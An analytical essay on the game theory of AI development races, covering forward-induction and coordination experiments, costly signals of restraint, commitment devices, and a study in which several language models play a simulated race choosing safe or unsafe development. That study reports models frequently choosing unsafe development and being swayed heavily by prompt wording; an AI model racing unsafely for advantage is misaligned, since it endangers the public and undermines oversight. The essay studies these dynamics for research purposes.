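
Dieter Balkenborg and Rosemarie Nagel (2016) tested a game in which forward induction conflicts with a focal, risk-dominant equilibrium. The first player should take the outside option if players expect the risk-dominant equilibrium after entry, but under forward induction she should enter. The data fit the first prediction much better. Balkenborg and Nagel add that theories of fairness, fitted to other experiments, also predict that forward induction should play no role in their game.

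This weakens the argument about the labs, because racing is the risk-dominant choice once Lab 1 has entered. If AI companies behaved like these participants, Lab 2 would race, and Lab 1 would do better to stay out and take 3.5. The stag hunt result of 1992 supports the argument, so the experiments on outside options do not settle whether it holds.

### Paying to play

In another group of experiments, people pay to enter a coordination game. *The Efficiency-Enhancing Effect of Auctioning the Right to Play* (Crawford and Broseta, 1998) tries to explain experiments in which a large group bid in every period for a smaller number of places. The price rose until a player could recover it only in the efficient equilibrium, and the players then converged to that equilibrium. Groups that played without an auction ended up in inefficient ones.

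This looks like forward induction, since nobody should pay more for a place than they expect to earn from it. But in Crawford and Broseta's model, the result comes from the players' uncertainty about each other and how they learn from earlier periods, and they argue that equilibrium refinements do not explain it. An auction also fills the places with the most optimistic bidders, which helps even if players infer nothing about each other.

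In *Loss-Avoidance and Forward Induction in Experimental Coordination Games*, Cachon and Camerer (1996) looked for an alternative to forward induction by making the fee compulsory. Paying an optional fee can reveal what a player expects, but paying a compulsory one can't, because everybody has to. If forward induction alone explained the effect, only the optional fee should improve coordination, but coordination improved under both.

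Their explanation is loss avoidance. The fee made players lose money in the inefficient equilibria, and players expected others to avoid strategies that always lose money. Standard game theory cannot account for this, because subtracting the same amount from all of a player's payoffs does not change the player's incentives.

But loss avoidance did not always work on its own. In *Loss Avoidance as Selection Principle*, Rydval and Ortmann explain that it helped in a game where payoffs depended on the group's median effort, but failed in a version where they depended on the lowest effort, unless the fee was optional and forward induction could help too. This is probably the best evidence for forward induction here. The lowest-effort version is also more like AI safety, where one careless developer may be enough to cause a disaster.

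Rydval and Ortmann then tested loss avoidance without forward induction. About 177 students in Prague, judging by the reported percentages, chose between a risky, cooperative move and a safe one in several stag hunts. They got no feedback between games, and the experimenters paid about 15% of the pairs for one game drawn at random.

In the basic game, two cooperators got 80 Czech koruna each, a safe player always got 50, and a lone cooperator got 10. Another version subtracted 60 from every payoff, so a safe player always lost 10. Two more versions tripled the stakes. In all four versions, a player should cooperate if the other player is more than 57% likely to cooperate.

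| Version | Both cooperate | Play safe | Cooperate alone | Students who cooperated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 80 | 50 | 10 | 48.0% |
| Basic minus 60 | 20 | −10 | −50 | 58.2% |
| Tripled | 240 | 150 | 30 | 47.5% |
| Tripled minus 180 | 60 | −30 | −150 | 47.5% |

With small stakes, the certain loss raised cooperation by about ten percentage points. This was just enough to change the better choice against a random opponent: playing safe was better in the basic game, but cooperating was slightly better when safety meant a loss. With tripled stakes the effect disappeared, and Rydval and Ortmann suggest that the fear of losing 150 (about five dollars) outweighed the wish to avoid a certain loss of 30.

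An unavoidable cost could therefore affect a race between the two labs even though it carries no information. Suppose a regulator charged each lab 3.5 whatever it did. Racing would then always lose money, while mutual restraint would still pay 0.5. Some students would probably expect restraint for this reason. But a lab that restrained alone would lose 3.5, and results from the tripled game suggest that a large possible loss can cancel the effect.

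This also makes a voluntary sacrifice harder to interpret. If a lab burnt money and its rival then held back, the rival might have reasoned about the lab's intentions, or it might simply have thought that nobody would settle for an outcome that now loses money.

### Visible investment and moving first

In business, the classic costly move is investment in capacity. Avinash Dixit argued in 1980 that an established firm can keep a competitor out by building more capacity than it would otherwise need. Kyle Bagwell and Garey Ramey later used forward induction to argue that the established firm may not be able to do this. A competitor that pays to enter shows that it expects to stay and make a profit, so the established firm should make room for it.

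Brandts, Cabrales and Charness ran experiments based on both models in *Forward induction and entry deterrence* (2007). They found strong evidence that forward induction affected most participants. Yet the established firm tended to keep the market in both games, and in the Dixit-style game it usually did so even without investing in capacity. Participants seemed to think that whoever moved first had the advantage.

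A rival may give way after a costly move for reasons that have little to do with the cost. If a leading AI company spent heavily on safety and others followed, they might have done so because it was the leader. To isolate the effect of cost, an experiment would have to compare the costly move with a free one made by the same player at the same point in the game.

### People in an AI race

The experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* put people in charge of two competing technology companies. In each round, both chose safe or unsafe development at the same time and then saw what the other had done. Safe development moved a company forward by 1 step, and unsafe development by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

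In each round, an unsafe player got 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while a safe player got 1 against a safe rival and 0.6 against an unsafe one. At the end, the player who was further ahead won a prize of 100, worth £2, and tied players split it. A winner, but not a loser, could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the maximum risk (10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had developed unsafely.

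To show what kind of game this is, the next table gives the expected payoffs if each player had to choose one kind of development for the whole race. The last column gives the share of unsafe choices that participants made from the second round on, when they were free to switch.

| Maximum risk | Both safe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Both unsafe | Safe against an unsafe rival | Confidence needed to play safe | Unsafe choices observed |
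|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 | Safe play never pays | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 | 68% | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 | 3% | 56.4% |

If the maximum risk is between 51.5% and 92.1%, mutual safety and mutual unsafe development are both equilibria of this simplified game. The confidence a player needs in its rival's safety before choosing to develop safely falls from 68% at a maximum risk of 60% to 3% at a maximum risk of 90%. The 68% figure is close to the two thirds that a lab needed in the coordination game.

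If players can switch between safe and unsafe development from round to round, a player whose rival always develops safely can develop unsafely once, stay safe afterwards and win by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, this carries a risk of under 7% and gives a payoff of about 103 instead of 59. With a maximum risk of 90%, the payoff is still about 99. Always developing safely is therefore never an equilibrium when players can switch.

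In the paper's four-strategy model, the two responsive strategies copy the rival's last move, one starting safe and the other unsafe. At a maximum risk of 10% or 60%, every equilibrium strategy starts unsafe. At 90%, the only equilibrium is to start safe and then copy. This strategy does well even against a rival who always develops unsafely, because it stays half a step behind, loses the race and so avoids the setback.

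So theory predicts a big difference between the groups with 60% and 90% risk, with or without switching, but the main preregistered test found none. The researchers later added a group with a 10% risk, which made more unsafe choices than the others. Of 471 people recruited online, 340 finished, 44% of them from South Africa. Their attitudes to risk, measured beforehand by a choice between gambles, did not predict how safely they played.

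In exploratory analyses, the odds of a participant making an unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high after the rival had just developed unsafely. Participants whose rival had been safe were more likely to switch to safe development. Most people therefore seem to have responded to what they saw the rival do, and pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model relies on this behaviour.

Even this result is less solid than it looks. In the preregistered statistical model, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the response to the rival's last move is less than half as strong as in the comparable exploratory model and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. Some pairs may have been more aggressive from the start. The paper warns against reading the associations as causal.

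The claim in the title, that falling behind drives unsafe development, has weaker support. When both players had just been safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter. This effect is barely significant, and it is not significant if the analysis leaves out the first-round choice. After a participant's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect is slightly in the opposite direction. Unsafe players also tend to be ahead because of their earlier unsafe choices, so it is hard to separate the effect of a lead from the habits that produced it.

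Responding to a rival's last move is different from forward induction. A participant who copies the rival needs no view about why the rival was safe, whereas forward induction could lead a player to trust a rival that had never had a chance to be safe. In this experiment, a player who is safe in the first round gives up 1.4 in payoff and half a step in the race, but copying and forward induction both predict that the rival would respond by being safe.

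### Language models in the same race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game. Each model played against copies of itself, giving 60 player records per model. The table shows the share of unsafe choices in the first five rounds and the strongest predictor of a player's later choices in a statistical model fitted to each group.

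| Players | Unsafe choices | Strongest predictor |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% | Who is ahead |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% | Rival's last move |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% | Maximum risk |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% | None stands out |
| People | 56% | Rival's last move |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | Maximum risk |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% | Maximum risk |

(The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models, and the rival's last move was its strongest predictor.)

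GPT-5.4-nano comes close to the human average but does not play like people. The rival's last move accounts for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for this model. People also varied much more. A clustering method found eleven typical patterns of play. Human participants showed all eleven, whereas every Claude Opus 5 player that the method could place fell into one of two.

Claude Opus 5's play looks most like what game theory predicts. It made almost only unsafe choices at a risk of 10% and almost only safe ones at high risk. The method gave the rival's last move the largest share for this model, but Pham and colleagues explain that the move only appeared to matter, because both copies were reacting to the same risk level. The overall unsafe rate of 33% also suggests that the model was nearly always safe at a risk of 60%, where both players need trust to choose safely. But it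 played against a copy of itself, and two copies that reason alike will coordinate without trust. This comparison therefore does not show whether the model would restrain itself against a different company's model.

A model can also give a sensible-looking answer without following the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a smaller model outside the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff only 17%. When they showed it the immediate consequences of each choice, its rate of unsafe choices rose from 52% to 61%. The rate ranged from 0% to about 33% across different cover stories for the same game.

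Instructions had an even larger effect. The researchers' prompts described the company's executive as anything from very cautious to very willing to take risks. In the models tested this way, moving from the most cautious description to the most risk-tolerant one raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. If companies ever let AI agents make decisions in a race, the wording of the instructions may therefore matter more than the payoffs.

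Pham and colleagues also ran small races with three to five players. GPT-5-nano developed unsafely in 16% of choices with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Pham and colleagues do not attribute these differences to group size, because the payoffs and prompt length also changed. They call all their findings exploratory.

### What a direct test would need

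None of these experiments lets a player give something up before an AI race to show that it will hold back. Players can make a sacrifice in the forward induction experiments, but those don't involve a race, and the race experiments don't include a separate sacrifice.

The game with a maximum risk of 60% would be a good place to combine the two kinds of experiment, provided each player had to choose one kind of development for the whole race, so that nobody could cheat with one unsafe round. A player who thinks a rival will be safe with a probability below 68% prefers unsafe development, and can then expect at most 41.7 from it. A player who burnt more than 14.5 and then developed unsafely would therefore expect less than the 27.2 that mutual unsafe development yields without burning. Burning up to 31.8 is worthwhile if it leads to mutual safety, because mutual safety yields that much more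 than mutual unsafe development. In the experiment's money, the range from 14.5 to 31.8 is 29p to 64p.

If one player chooses to burn 20 and the other sees it, forward induction predicts that the other will choose safety. The experiment would also need two control groups, one in which the first player must burn the 20 and another in which the burn is voluntary but the rival learns of it only after choosing. If rivals were equally safe after a compulsory burn, the burn would not be acting as a signal. If players who burned were safer but their rivals were not, the burn would only show which people are cautious. After a burn of 20, a race still earns the player 7.2 on average, so players have less reason to avoid it as a losing outcome. After a burn of 30, it would lose money, and loss avoidance could also lead players to choose safety.

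Such an experiment would still leave out the shared danger. In the AI race game, a setback hurts only the winner who took the risk, so a player's only reason to fear the rival's unsafe development is that the rival may win. In the labs' game and in Fudenberg and Koh's models, one developer's disaster hurts everybody, which gives each side a stronger reason to want the other to be safe and to care what the other's choices reveal. Volunteers playing for a few pounds are also in a very different position from a board that has spent billions on data centres and answers to investors.

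## What a unilateral safety investment tells a rival

Unlike burning money, spending on safety usually does more than lower the spender's payoff. If Lab 1 hires safety researchers, delays a model or hands some of its chips to an outside trustee, it loses money, but it may also change what it will want to do next year, and its willingness to pay may show what kind of lab it is. Lab 2 should draw a different conclusion from each of these effects.

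### Three effects of one investment

An investment is a sunk cost if Lab 1 pays the same amount whatever it does afterwards. Like burning money, such an investment does not change whether Lab 1 prefers racing or restraint. Lab 2 can infer something from the payment only if paying and then racing would leave Lab 1 with less than the payoff of 2 it could have had by racing without paying.

An investment is a commitment if it changes which later move is better for Lab 1. The test is whether a lab that wanted to race before the investment would still want to afterward. In the prisoner's dilemma, where racing alone has a payoff of 5 and mutual restraint has a payoff of 4, an investment that lowers a lab's payoff from racing by more than 1 makes restraint its best reply to a restrained rival. Lab 2 then needs to know only the new payoffs, not Lab 1's motives.

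A safety investment signals Lab 1's type, meaning a lasting characteristic such as how much it values winning, if some types of lab would make the investment and others would not. Lab 2 has to consider whether a lab of another type would have made the same investment to disguise its type.

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes sunk costs from tied hands. A government sinks costs by mobilizing troops, which it has to pay for whether or not a war follows. It ties its hands by making a public threat or promise that its voters will punish it for breaking. Martin (2010) writes in *International Institutions* that writers on international relations had often confused commitment with signalling before Fearon separated them.

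Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, points out that mobilization costs money and also improves a government's chance of winning a war, which makes carrying out the threat more attractive. Governments can bluff in equilibrium in his model, but not in models where mobilization has only one of these effects. Safety spending can also change incentives, but in a way that undermines the signal, because safer systems can make racing more attractive to a lab that has promised not to race.

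### Which labs would have paid

In *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, Cho and Kreps (1987) proposed the intuitive criterion, a test of equilibria in games where a sender's signal can reveal its type. The test applies to a signal that no type sends in the equilibrium. The receiver should rule out every type that would do worse by sending the signal than in the equilibrium, even if the receiver gave the response that type likes best. If one of the remaining types would then be sure to gain by sending the signal, the equilibrium fails the test.

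Suppose half of the labs in Lab 1's position are cautious, with the payoffs of the coordination game, and the other half are racers, for whom racing alone is worth 5. Lab 2 cannot tell them apart. Racers always race, so Lab 2 can expect restraint at most half the time. It would have to expect restraint at least two thirds of the time to hold back itself, so it races, and every lab gets 2.

Suppose Lab 1 can now hand a share of its chips to an outside trustee for several years. Doing so lowers a cautious lab's payoff by 1 and a racer's by 3.5, because a racer has more use for the chips. Even if Lab 2 responded with restraint, a racer would get at most 5 − 3.5 = 1.5, less than the 2 it gets already, while a cautious lab could get 4 − 1 = 3. Under the intuitive criterion, Lab 2 must conclude that a lab that hands over the chips is cautious.

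Lab 2 still cannot be sure that Lab 1 will restrain, because cautious labs also race when they expect a race. (This problem does not arise in Cho and Kreps's signalling games, because only the receiver moves after the signal.) The burning-money argument resolves Lab 2's uncertainty, since a cautious lab would not give up more than 0.67 and then race. If a cautious lab gave up only 0.3 by making the transfer, Lab 2 would know what kind of lab it faced but not whether that lab planned to race.

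The intuitive criterion is a form of forward induction, because the receiver explains a surprising act by asking who could have gained from it. According to *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, models of costly signalling typically rely on such a refinement to narrow their equilibria.

Critics think the criterion rejects too much. In Spence's job-market model, it rules out every equilibrium in which able and less able workers get the same education, even if nearly all workers are able and would be better off without the extra schooling. The labs' game avoids this problem because, if 90% of labs were cautious, Lab 2 would show restraint without any signal, and a cautious lab already getting a payoff of 4 would gain nothing by giving up its chips. The other 10% would still take advantage of Lab 2.

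The criterion also assumes that a receiver can work out the meaning of an act it has never seen. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare (2024) lists some alternatives, including models in which receivers learn what unusual signals mean from experience.

### When a racer would make the same investment

Suppose the labs would race if Lab 1 did nothing, and Lab 1 spends 1.5 on safety. With burnt money, this amount was enough to show that Lab 1 would restrain. But part of the money may come back, for example if better testing prevents an expensive failure or wins customers. The next table shows how the conclusion depends on when the money comes back. The fourth column gives how confident Lab 1 must be that Lab 2 will restrain before Lab 1 prefers restraint.

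| What Lab 1 gets back from 1.5 | Most it can get by racing | Most it can get by restraining | Confidence needed to restrain | Could a lab that plans to race gain by spending? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.5 | 2.5 | 67% | No |
| 0.8 if it races | 2.3 | 2.5 | 93% | Yes |
| 0.8 whatever it does | 2.3 | 3.3 | 67% | No, but only just |
| 0.8 if it restrains | 1.5 | 3.3 | 40% | No |
| All 1.5 if it restrains | 1.5 | 4 | 17% | No |

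In the second row, investing and then racing gives Lab 1 up to 3 − 1.5 + 0.8 = 2.3, more than the 2 it can get by racing without investing. If Lab 1 thinks Lab 2 is 80% likely to restrain after the investment, it expects 2.1 from investing and racing, but only 1.7 from investing and restraining. Lab 2 can no longer rule out that Lab 1 will race, so it has no reason to restrain. With these payoffs, the inference fails when the return from racing exceeds about 0.63, or 42% of the outlay.

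The same return does less harm if Lab 1 also gets it by restraining. The investment then works like burnt money with a real loss of 0.7, just above the 0.67 needed to convince Lab 2.

An AI provider can have commercial reasons to spend on safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells access to an AI model to firms that build products on it. Accidents such as bad advice or toxic output damage the firms' reputations or lead to penalties. Only the firms bear these losses, but both they and the provider invest in safety to reduce them and raise profits. A provider that was racing would have the same reasons to invest.

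Lab 2 should therefore count only what Lab 1 spends beyond what a racer would spend. If a racer would spend 1.2 on safety for commercial reasons, a lab that spends 1.5 has sacrificed at most 0.3. Patell and Guest make a similar point about research on getting models to follow written rules. Developers and governments want this research anyway, so it may not show much without a public promise of restraint.

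### Making racing safer or making it dearer

Some safety work reduces the danger of racing. If better safety methods raise the payoff from racing alone in the coordination game from 3 to 3.5, and the payoff from a joint race from 2 to 2.5, a lab must be 83% confident that its rival will restrain itself before it does the same, up from 67%. If the payoff from racing alone rises above 4, mutual restraint is no longer an equilibrium. The methods may still be worth having because they make a race less deadly, but investing in them does not show that the lab intends to avoid one.

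Other safety work brings forward the date when development can safely continue. With the numbers from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, racing and pacing were both equilibria at a constant hazard of 0.9. If extra money raised the speed of safety research from 0.5 to 0.8, the two cutoffs would fall to 0.2 and 0.4, and pacing would be the only equilibrium. If the money instead halved the hazard of running ahead of safety research, to 0.45, racing would be the only equilibrium. Each firm would get 0.408 from racing and 0.400 from pacing, so the firms would accept a real chance of disaster for a 2% gain.

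A lab that wants to show restraint does better to take a step that lowers its own payoff from racing, such as admitting an outside evaluator who reports its internal progress. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and a detection lag of three months, a firm that races in secret against a pacing rival gets a payoff of 0.377. If an evaluator shortens the lag to 18 days, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives 0.353, which is closer to the 0.345 from racing openly and further below the 0.40 from pacing. A firm that also burns money to show that it plans no secret race would then have to burn only about 0.008 instead of 0.032.

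A lab can also make racing less attractive to itself by giving up a lead, which is worth more to a lab that hopes to win than to one that plans to pace. But the rival keeps whatever ground it gains. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which concerns pauses between states, includes a proof that a leader will lose its lead if it advances more slowly than the follower does through its own research, unless the leader finishes first. Even a slowdown that preserves the lead shortens the time the follower would later need to catch up.

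Publishing research can also make racing less rewarding, because a lab can't gain a lead from results that its rivals also have. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), open-source development slows competing labs to the pace they would choose together. According to the paper, real releases fall short of this ideal because they come late, labs keep some research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

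### A rival that benefits without paying

Lab 2 may also benefit from Lab 1's safety work without doing any itself. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each lab considers only its own share of the common danger, which is a fifth if there are five labs. Suppose, for example, that a safety project costs 3 and reduces the danger to all five labs by 10 in total. The lab that pays for it gets 2 of the benefit and so loses 1 overall, while each of the others gets 2 for nothing.

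Shared safety work is in one way a better signal than work a lab keeps private, because the lab that does it makes a sacrifice. But other labs then have less reason to start their own safety projects, and they may use the shared work to go faster. For example, if Lab 1 publishes a method that raises Lab 2's payoff from racing alone from 3 to 4.2, Lab 2 will race even if it is certain that Lab 1 will choose restraint.

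A method that works only at low speed would avoid this problem, since a racing lab could not use it. Lab 1 could also share its methods only with labs that accept the same limits, which would make racing less attractive to Lab 2.

### When a state promises not to use its power

*Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest's February 2026 paper on American promises not to crush other countries, is about how states use AI and explicitly leaves out the option of not building superintelligence. Its models are still relevant to the labs' game, because a state that intends to dominate others also wants them to think it does not.

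In these models, State A is either restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A chooses a signal of size *m*. State B sees the signal and decides whether to start a preventive war, which reduces each side's payoff by *c*. If B holds off, A acquires overwhelming power and can use it to dominate B. Domination is worth *V*<sub>D</sub> to an aggressive A and nothing to a restrained one. It reduces B's payoff by *V*<sub>B</sub>, which is more than *c*. If A leaves B alone, both get 0.

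Patell and Guest solve the game for four kinds of signal from Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2021). The kinds differ in when A pays and whether the payment depends on what A does later.

| Signal | When A pays | Example | Can it stop an aggressive A from dominating B? | Can it show which kind of state A is? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, only if A dominates B | A public promise | Yes, if *m* is at least *V*<sub>D</sub> | Only under an extra assumption |
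| Sunk cost | At once, whatever A does | Spending on mobilization | No | No |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever A does | Upkeep of a foreign base | No | No |
| Reducible cost | At once, but A recovers it by leaving B alone | Assets that a third party holds | Yes, if *m* is at least *V*<sub>D</sub> | Only under an extra assumption |

Let *c* be 2, *V*<sub>D</sub> 10 and *V*<sub>B</sub> 20. To avoid a war, A would pay a sunk cost of up to 2 if it is restrained and up to 12 if it is aggressive, because peace would also give an aggressive A the chance to dominate B. Any sunk cost high enough to deter an aggressive A would therefore deter a restrained one too. Instalment costs fail to distinguish the two types for the same reason.

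A state can use sunk costs to show that it will fight. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (2026) has an equilibrium in which only a defender that places a high value on what it is protecting burns money. That defender gains more from deterring an attack, so it will pay more for the signal. In Patell and Guest's game, by contrast, the aggressive state gains more from a reputation for restraint.

If A ties its hands, a penalty of at least 10 removes any gain an aggressive A could get from domination, so both types of A send the signal and leave B alone. B doesn't learn A's type from the signal, but it doesn't need to, since neither type will try to dominate it. If A refused to tie its hands, B would suspect it of aggression and go to war. The intuitive criterion allows this suspicion because only an aggressive A could gain by refusing.

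To separate the two kinds of state, Patell and Guest have to assume that an aggressive A also fears leaving its power unused, perhaps because B might catch up. Suppose leaving it unused lowers A's payoff by *r*. The signal reveals A's type if *V*<sub>D</sub> is at most *m* − *c* and *c* is at most *r*. In the example, *m* must be at least 12 and *r* at least 2. But in this equilibrium the aggressive state sends no signal and B goes to war with it, so learning A's type does not always prevent war.

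### When power or intentions change

Patell and Guest describe a power-shift problem, in which a penalty set today has to work after A has become far stronger. Overwhelming power makes this problem worse. If domination turns out to be worth 1,000 instead of 10, a penalty of 10 will not stop an aggressive A. If AI also makes A much richer, a deposit that is large today may become trivial.

Patell and Guest think that reducible costs are among the more promising signals, because a third party could hold as large a deposit as the parties could agree on. They suggest that the United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, so that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. They also suggest depositing things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. An aggressive state might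 still take its deposit back by force. The host could reduce this risk by destroying the assets as soon as it noticed an attack on B.

The type-shift problem is that A's intentions may change after it sends the signal. Leaders leave office, and those who stay may become more aggressive as domination becomes achievable. If a restrained A has a probability *p* of turning aggressive, B holds off only if *p* is at most *c*/*V*<sub>B</sub>, which is 10% in the example.

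Patell and Guest use this condition to show how the equilibrium with tied hands can break down, but the condition seems to apply only when B relies on A's good intentions. If the penalty is at least *V*<sub>D</sub>, even an aggressive A would leave B alone, so a change of government matters only if the new leaders value domination more than the penalty. This is a strong argument for commitment over signals of type, provided the penalty can be large enough.

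The same threshold helps a state that its rival only slightly suspects. In the example, B goes to war if it thinks the chance of domination is 15%, but a signal that lowers its estimate to 8% would prevent this. Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is more feasible when adversaries are uncertain about America's capabilities and intentions than when they are sure that America can dominate them and intends to.

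Both problems affect companies too. A bond that seems large when a lab posts it may be small compared with the value of winning a few years later, and a new chief executive can abandon a strategy that their predecessor sincerely adopted.

### How signals gain and lose meaning

Rivals can also learn from experience what safety measures mean, without reasoning about payoffs. Rosenstock's *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) is an early account of this for AI. She uses "beneficence signaling" for all the ways developers can show one another, users and regulators that their work is likely to benefit society. The paper develops a framework but does not solve a model of an AI race.

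She starts with a game in which a sender sees whether a coin lands heads or tails and sends one of two messages, and a receiver guesses the result. Neither message means anything at first. If both players gain from a correct guess, they settle on a code, either by trial and error or because others copy the senders and receivers who happen to match and so do better. Likewise, a safety pledge means restraint only if the developers who make such pledges actually restrain themselves. She adds that receivers can't detect intentions directly.

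Rosenstock prefers signals that are hard to fake. A gazelle that leaps high in front of a predator shows that it is agile, because a slow gazelle could not do it. Bright colours warn predators that a frog is poisonous, but harmless frogs can have them too. Where a signal is easy to fake, a cost can also make it reliable, as long as it does not burden honest senders too much. In her earlier work with Cailin O'Connor on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, costly or hard-to-fake apologies allowed cooperation to evolve. This required that the same players interact enough times and that some of them accept apologies despite the risk.

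She also warns that rewards can destroy a signal. Suppose 30 of the 35 developers with a certain safety programme restrain themselves. The programme is then good evidence of restraint, because 86% is more than the two thirds Lab 2 needs. If investors or regulators start to favour developers with the programme, and 15 more racers adopt the same programme, the share falls to 60% and Lab 2 should race.

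This account works for measures that many developers have adopted over several years. It helps less with an unprecedented act by one of a few leading labs, because a rival can interpret that act only by considering who would have done it and why.

### Warnings that look like tactics

A lab that finds evidence of danger may want to warn its rivals, but they might not believe it. In *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, two labs each have a private warning system and decide whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show their evidence to the other. Each knows its rival would benefit from frightening it into slowing down, so a warning can look like manipulation.

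Suppose Lab 2 thinks there is a 20% chance that a new kind of system is dangerous. Suppose also that Lab 1 would always warn Lab 2 if it found a danger, and would bluff half the time if it found none. A warning would then raise Lab 2's estimate only to 33%. Lab 1 would have to bluff less than a quarter of the time for a warning to raise the estimate above 50%.

The model has two main results. One is a "hysteresis trap", in which labs are so afraid of losing their position in the race that they would act only at too high a level of risk, so even compelling warnings do not lead to joint action. The other is that a lab can lose its rival's trust by disclosing only the evidence that makes a warning look more severe. For example, if a test gives a false alarm 10% of the time, a lab that runs 20 such tests has an 88% chance of at least one alarm when nothing is wrong. One alarming result is therefore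 weak evidence unless Lab 2 knows how many tests Lab 1 ran.

In the model, a warning is most credible when the rival can almost verify the evidence on its own. This suggests that labs of similar ability can warn each other more effectively than a leader can warn a distant follower. Lab 1 can also make its warning more credible by starting the costly safety project, because a bluffer would have to pay for a project it did not need.

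Safety measures can also reveal information a lab did not mean to disclose. A rival may take a sudden increase in security or a delayed release as a sign that the lab has built something powerful. *Information Hazards in AI Races* explains that a developer that overestimates its rival may put too much into capability, which raises the risk, while one that learns it is far behind may give up the race. Patell and Guest see a similar danger in new rules for AI-derived weapons. The rules might reassure adversaries but also suggest that such weapons are coming.

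Even a warning that everyone believes, such as the limited AI disaster that some people expect to bring rivals together as a kind of Chernobyl moment, may not slow a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that a warning shot helps only if it leads to measures that change the players' payoffs, such as liability rules, or windfall clauses that oblige the winner to share its gains. Its model assumes that the rival will deploy anyway, so the size of the disaster deters nobody. If a state thinks its own system has a 50% chance of success and its rival's only 40%, doubling the size of the disaster from 100 to 200 adds 10 to its gain from deploying first. In the coordination game, however, evidence of greater danger lowers the payoff from racing, which makes restraint easier.

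### A checklist for an investment

Lab 2 can treat an investment as evidence of restraint if it meets four conditions.

1. **It is visible.** Lab 2 must see the investment and have a fair idea of its real cost to Lab 1. If restraint depends on inspection afterwards, the inspection has to keep up with the technology. According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, computing power keeps growing during a pause, so a state that cheats can reach the frozen frontier sooner. If power doubles every year, a gap that takes twelve months to close today will take six in a year's time.
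2. **It is costly to a racer.** Investing and then racing must be worth less to Lab 1 than racing without investing. A high price is not enough if a racer gets much of the money back or gains more than a sincere lab from Lab 2's trust.
3. **It is hard to reverse.** If Lab 1 spends 1.5 and can recover 0.8 when it decides to race, it is in the same position as a lab whose safety work returns 0.8 in a race.
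4. **Mutual restraint is an equilibrium after the investment.** This has to be true for both labs, because Lab 2 also has to prefer restraint once it trusts Lab 1.

The next table applies the first three conditions to some possible acts.

| Act by Lab 1 | Visible | Costly to a racer | Hard to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gift to an unrelated cause | Yes, though its real cost may not be | Yes, but a hidden racer may still pay | Yes |
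| More safety researchers | Partly | Often not, because they also help in a race | No |
| Published safety method | Yes | No, if it makes racing safer | Yes |
| Public pledge | Yes | Only if breaking it has a price | Usually not |
| Chips held by a trustee | Yes | Yes, if the lab needs them to race | Yes, until the term ends |
| Evaluator who reports internal progress | Yes | Yes, because a secret lead shrinks | Only if the lab cannot end the access |

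The fourth condition also depends on Lab 2. Suppose either lab would get 5 by racing alone, and only Lab 1 deposits a bond, of 1.5, that it loses if it races. The bond makes restraint Lab 1's best reply if Lab 2 restrains itself, but Lab 2 still does better by racing, whatever Lab 1 does. Lab 1 then gets 0 if it restrains itself, or 0.5 if it races and loses the bond. Without the bond, it would have got 2. In this game, Lab 1 should offer the bond only on condition that Lab 2 deposits one too.

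## Public acts of restraint by AI developers and how rivals responded

Heads of AI companies have often offered to show restraint only if their rivals do the same, just as Lab 1 should post the bond only if Lab 2 does. Hassabis did so at Davos in January 2026, and by June Anthropic had pledged to slow down on condition that every rival did too. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, dismisses the pledge on the grounds that at least one rival will always refuse.

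A company gives up nothing by offering to stop if the others do, and the offer doesn't reveal which game the company thinks it is playing. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would make the same offer, then break its promise once the others had stopped.

Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have also taken steps that required them to give something up. A rival would want to know how much the company gave up with each step, who can check it, and whether the company can reverse it.

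### Outside evaluators

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed on 12 September that every leading AI company give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree to limit the pace of development, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. Anthropic took on the first step immediately, regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei called this step the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

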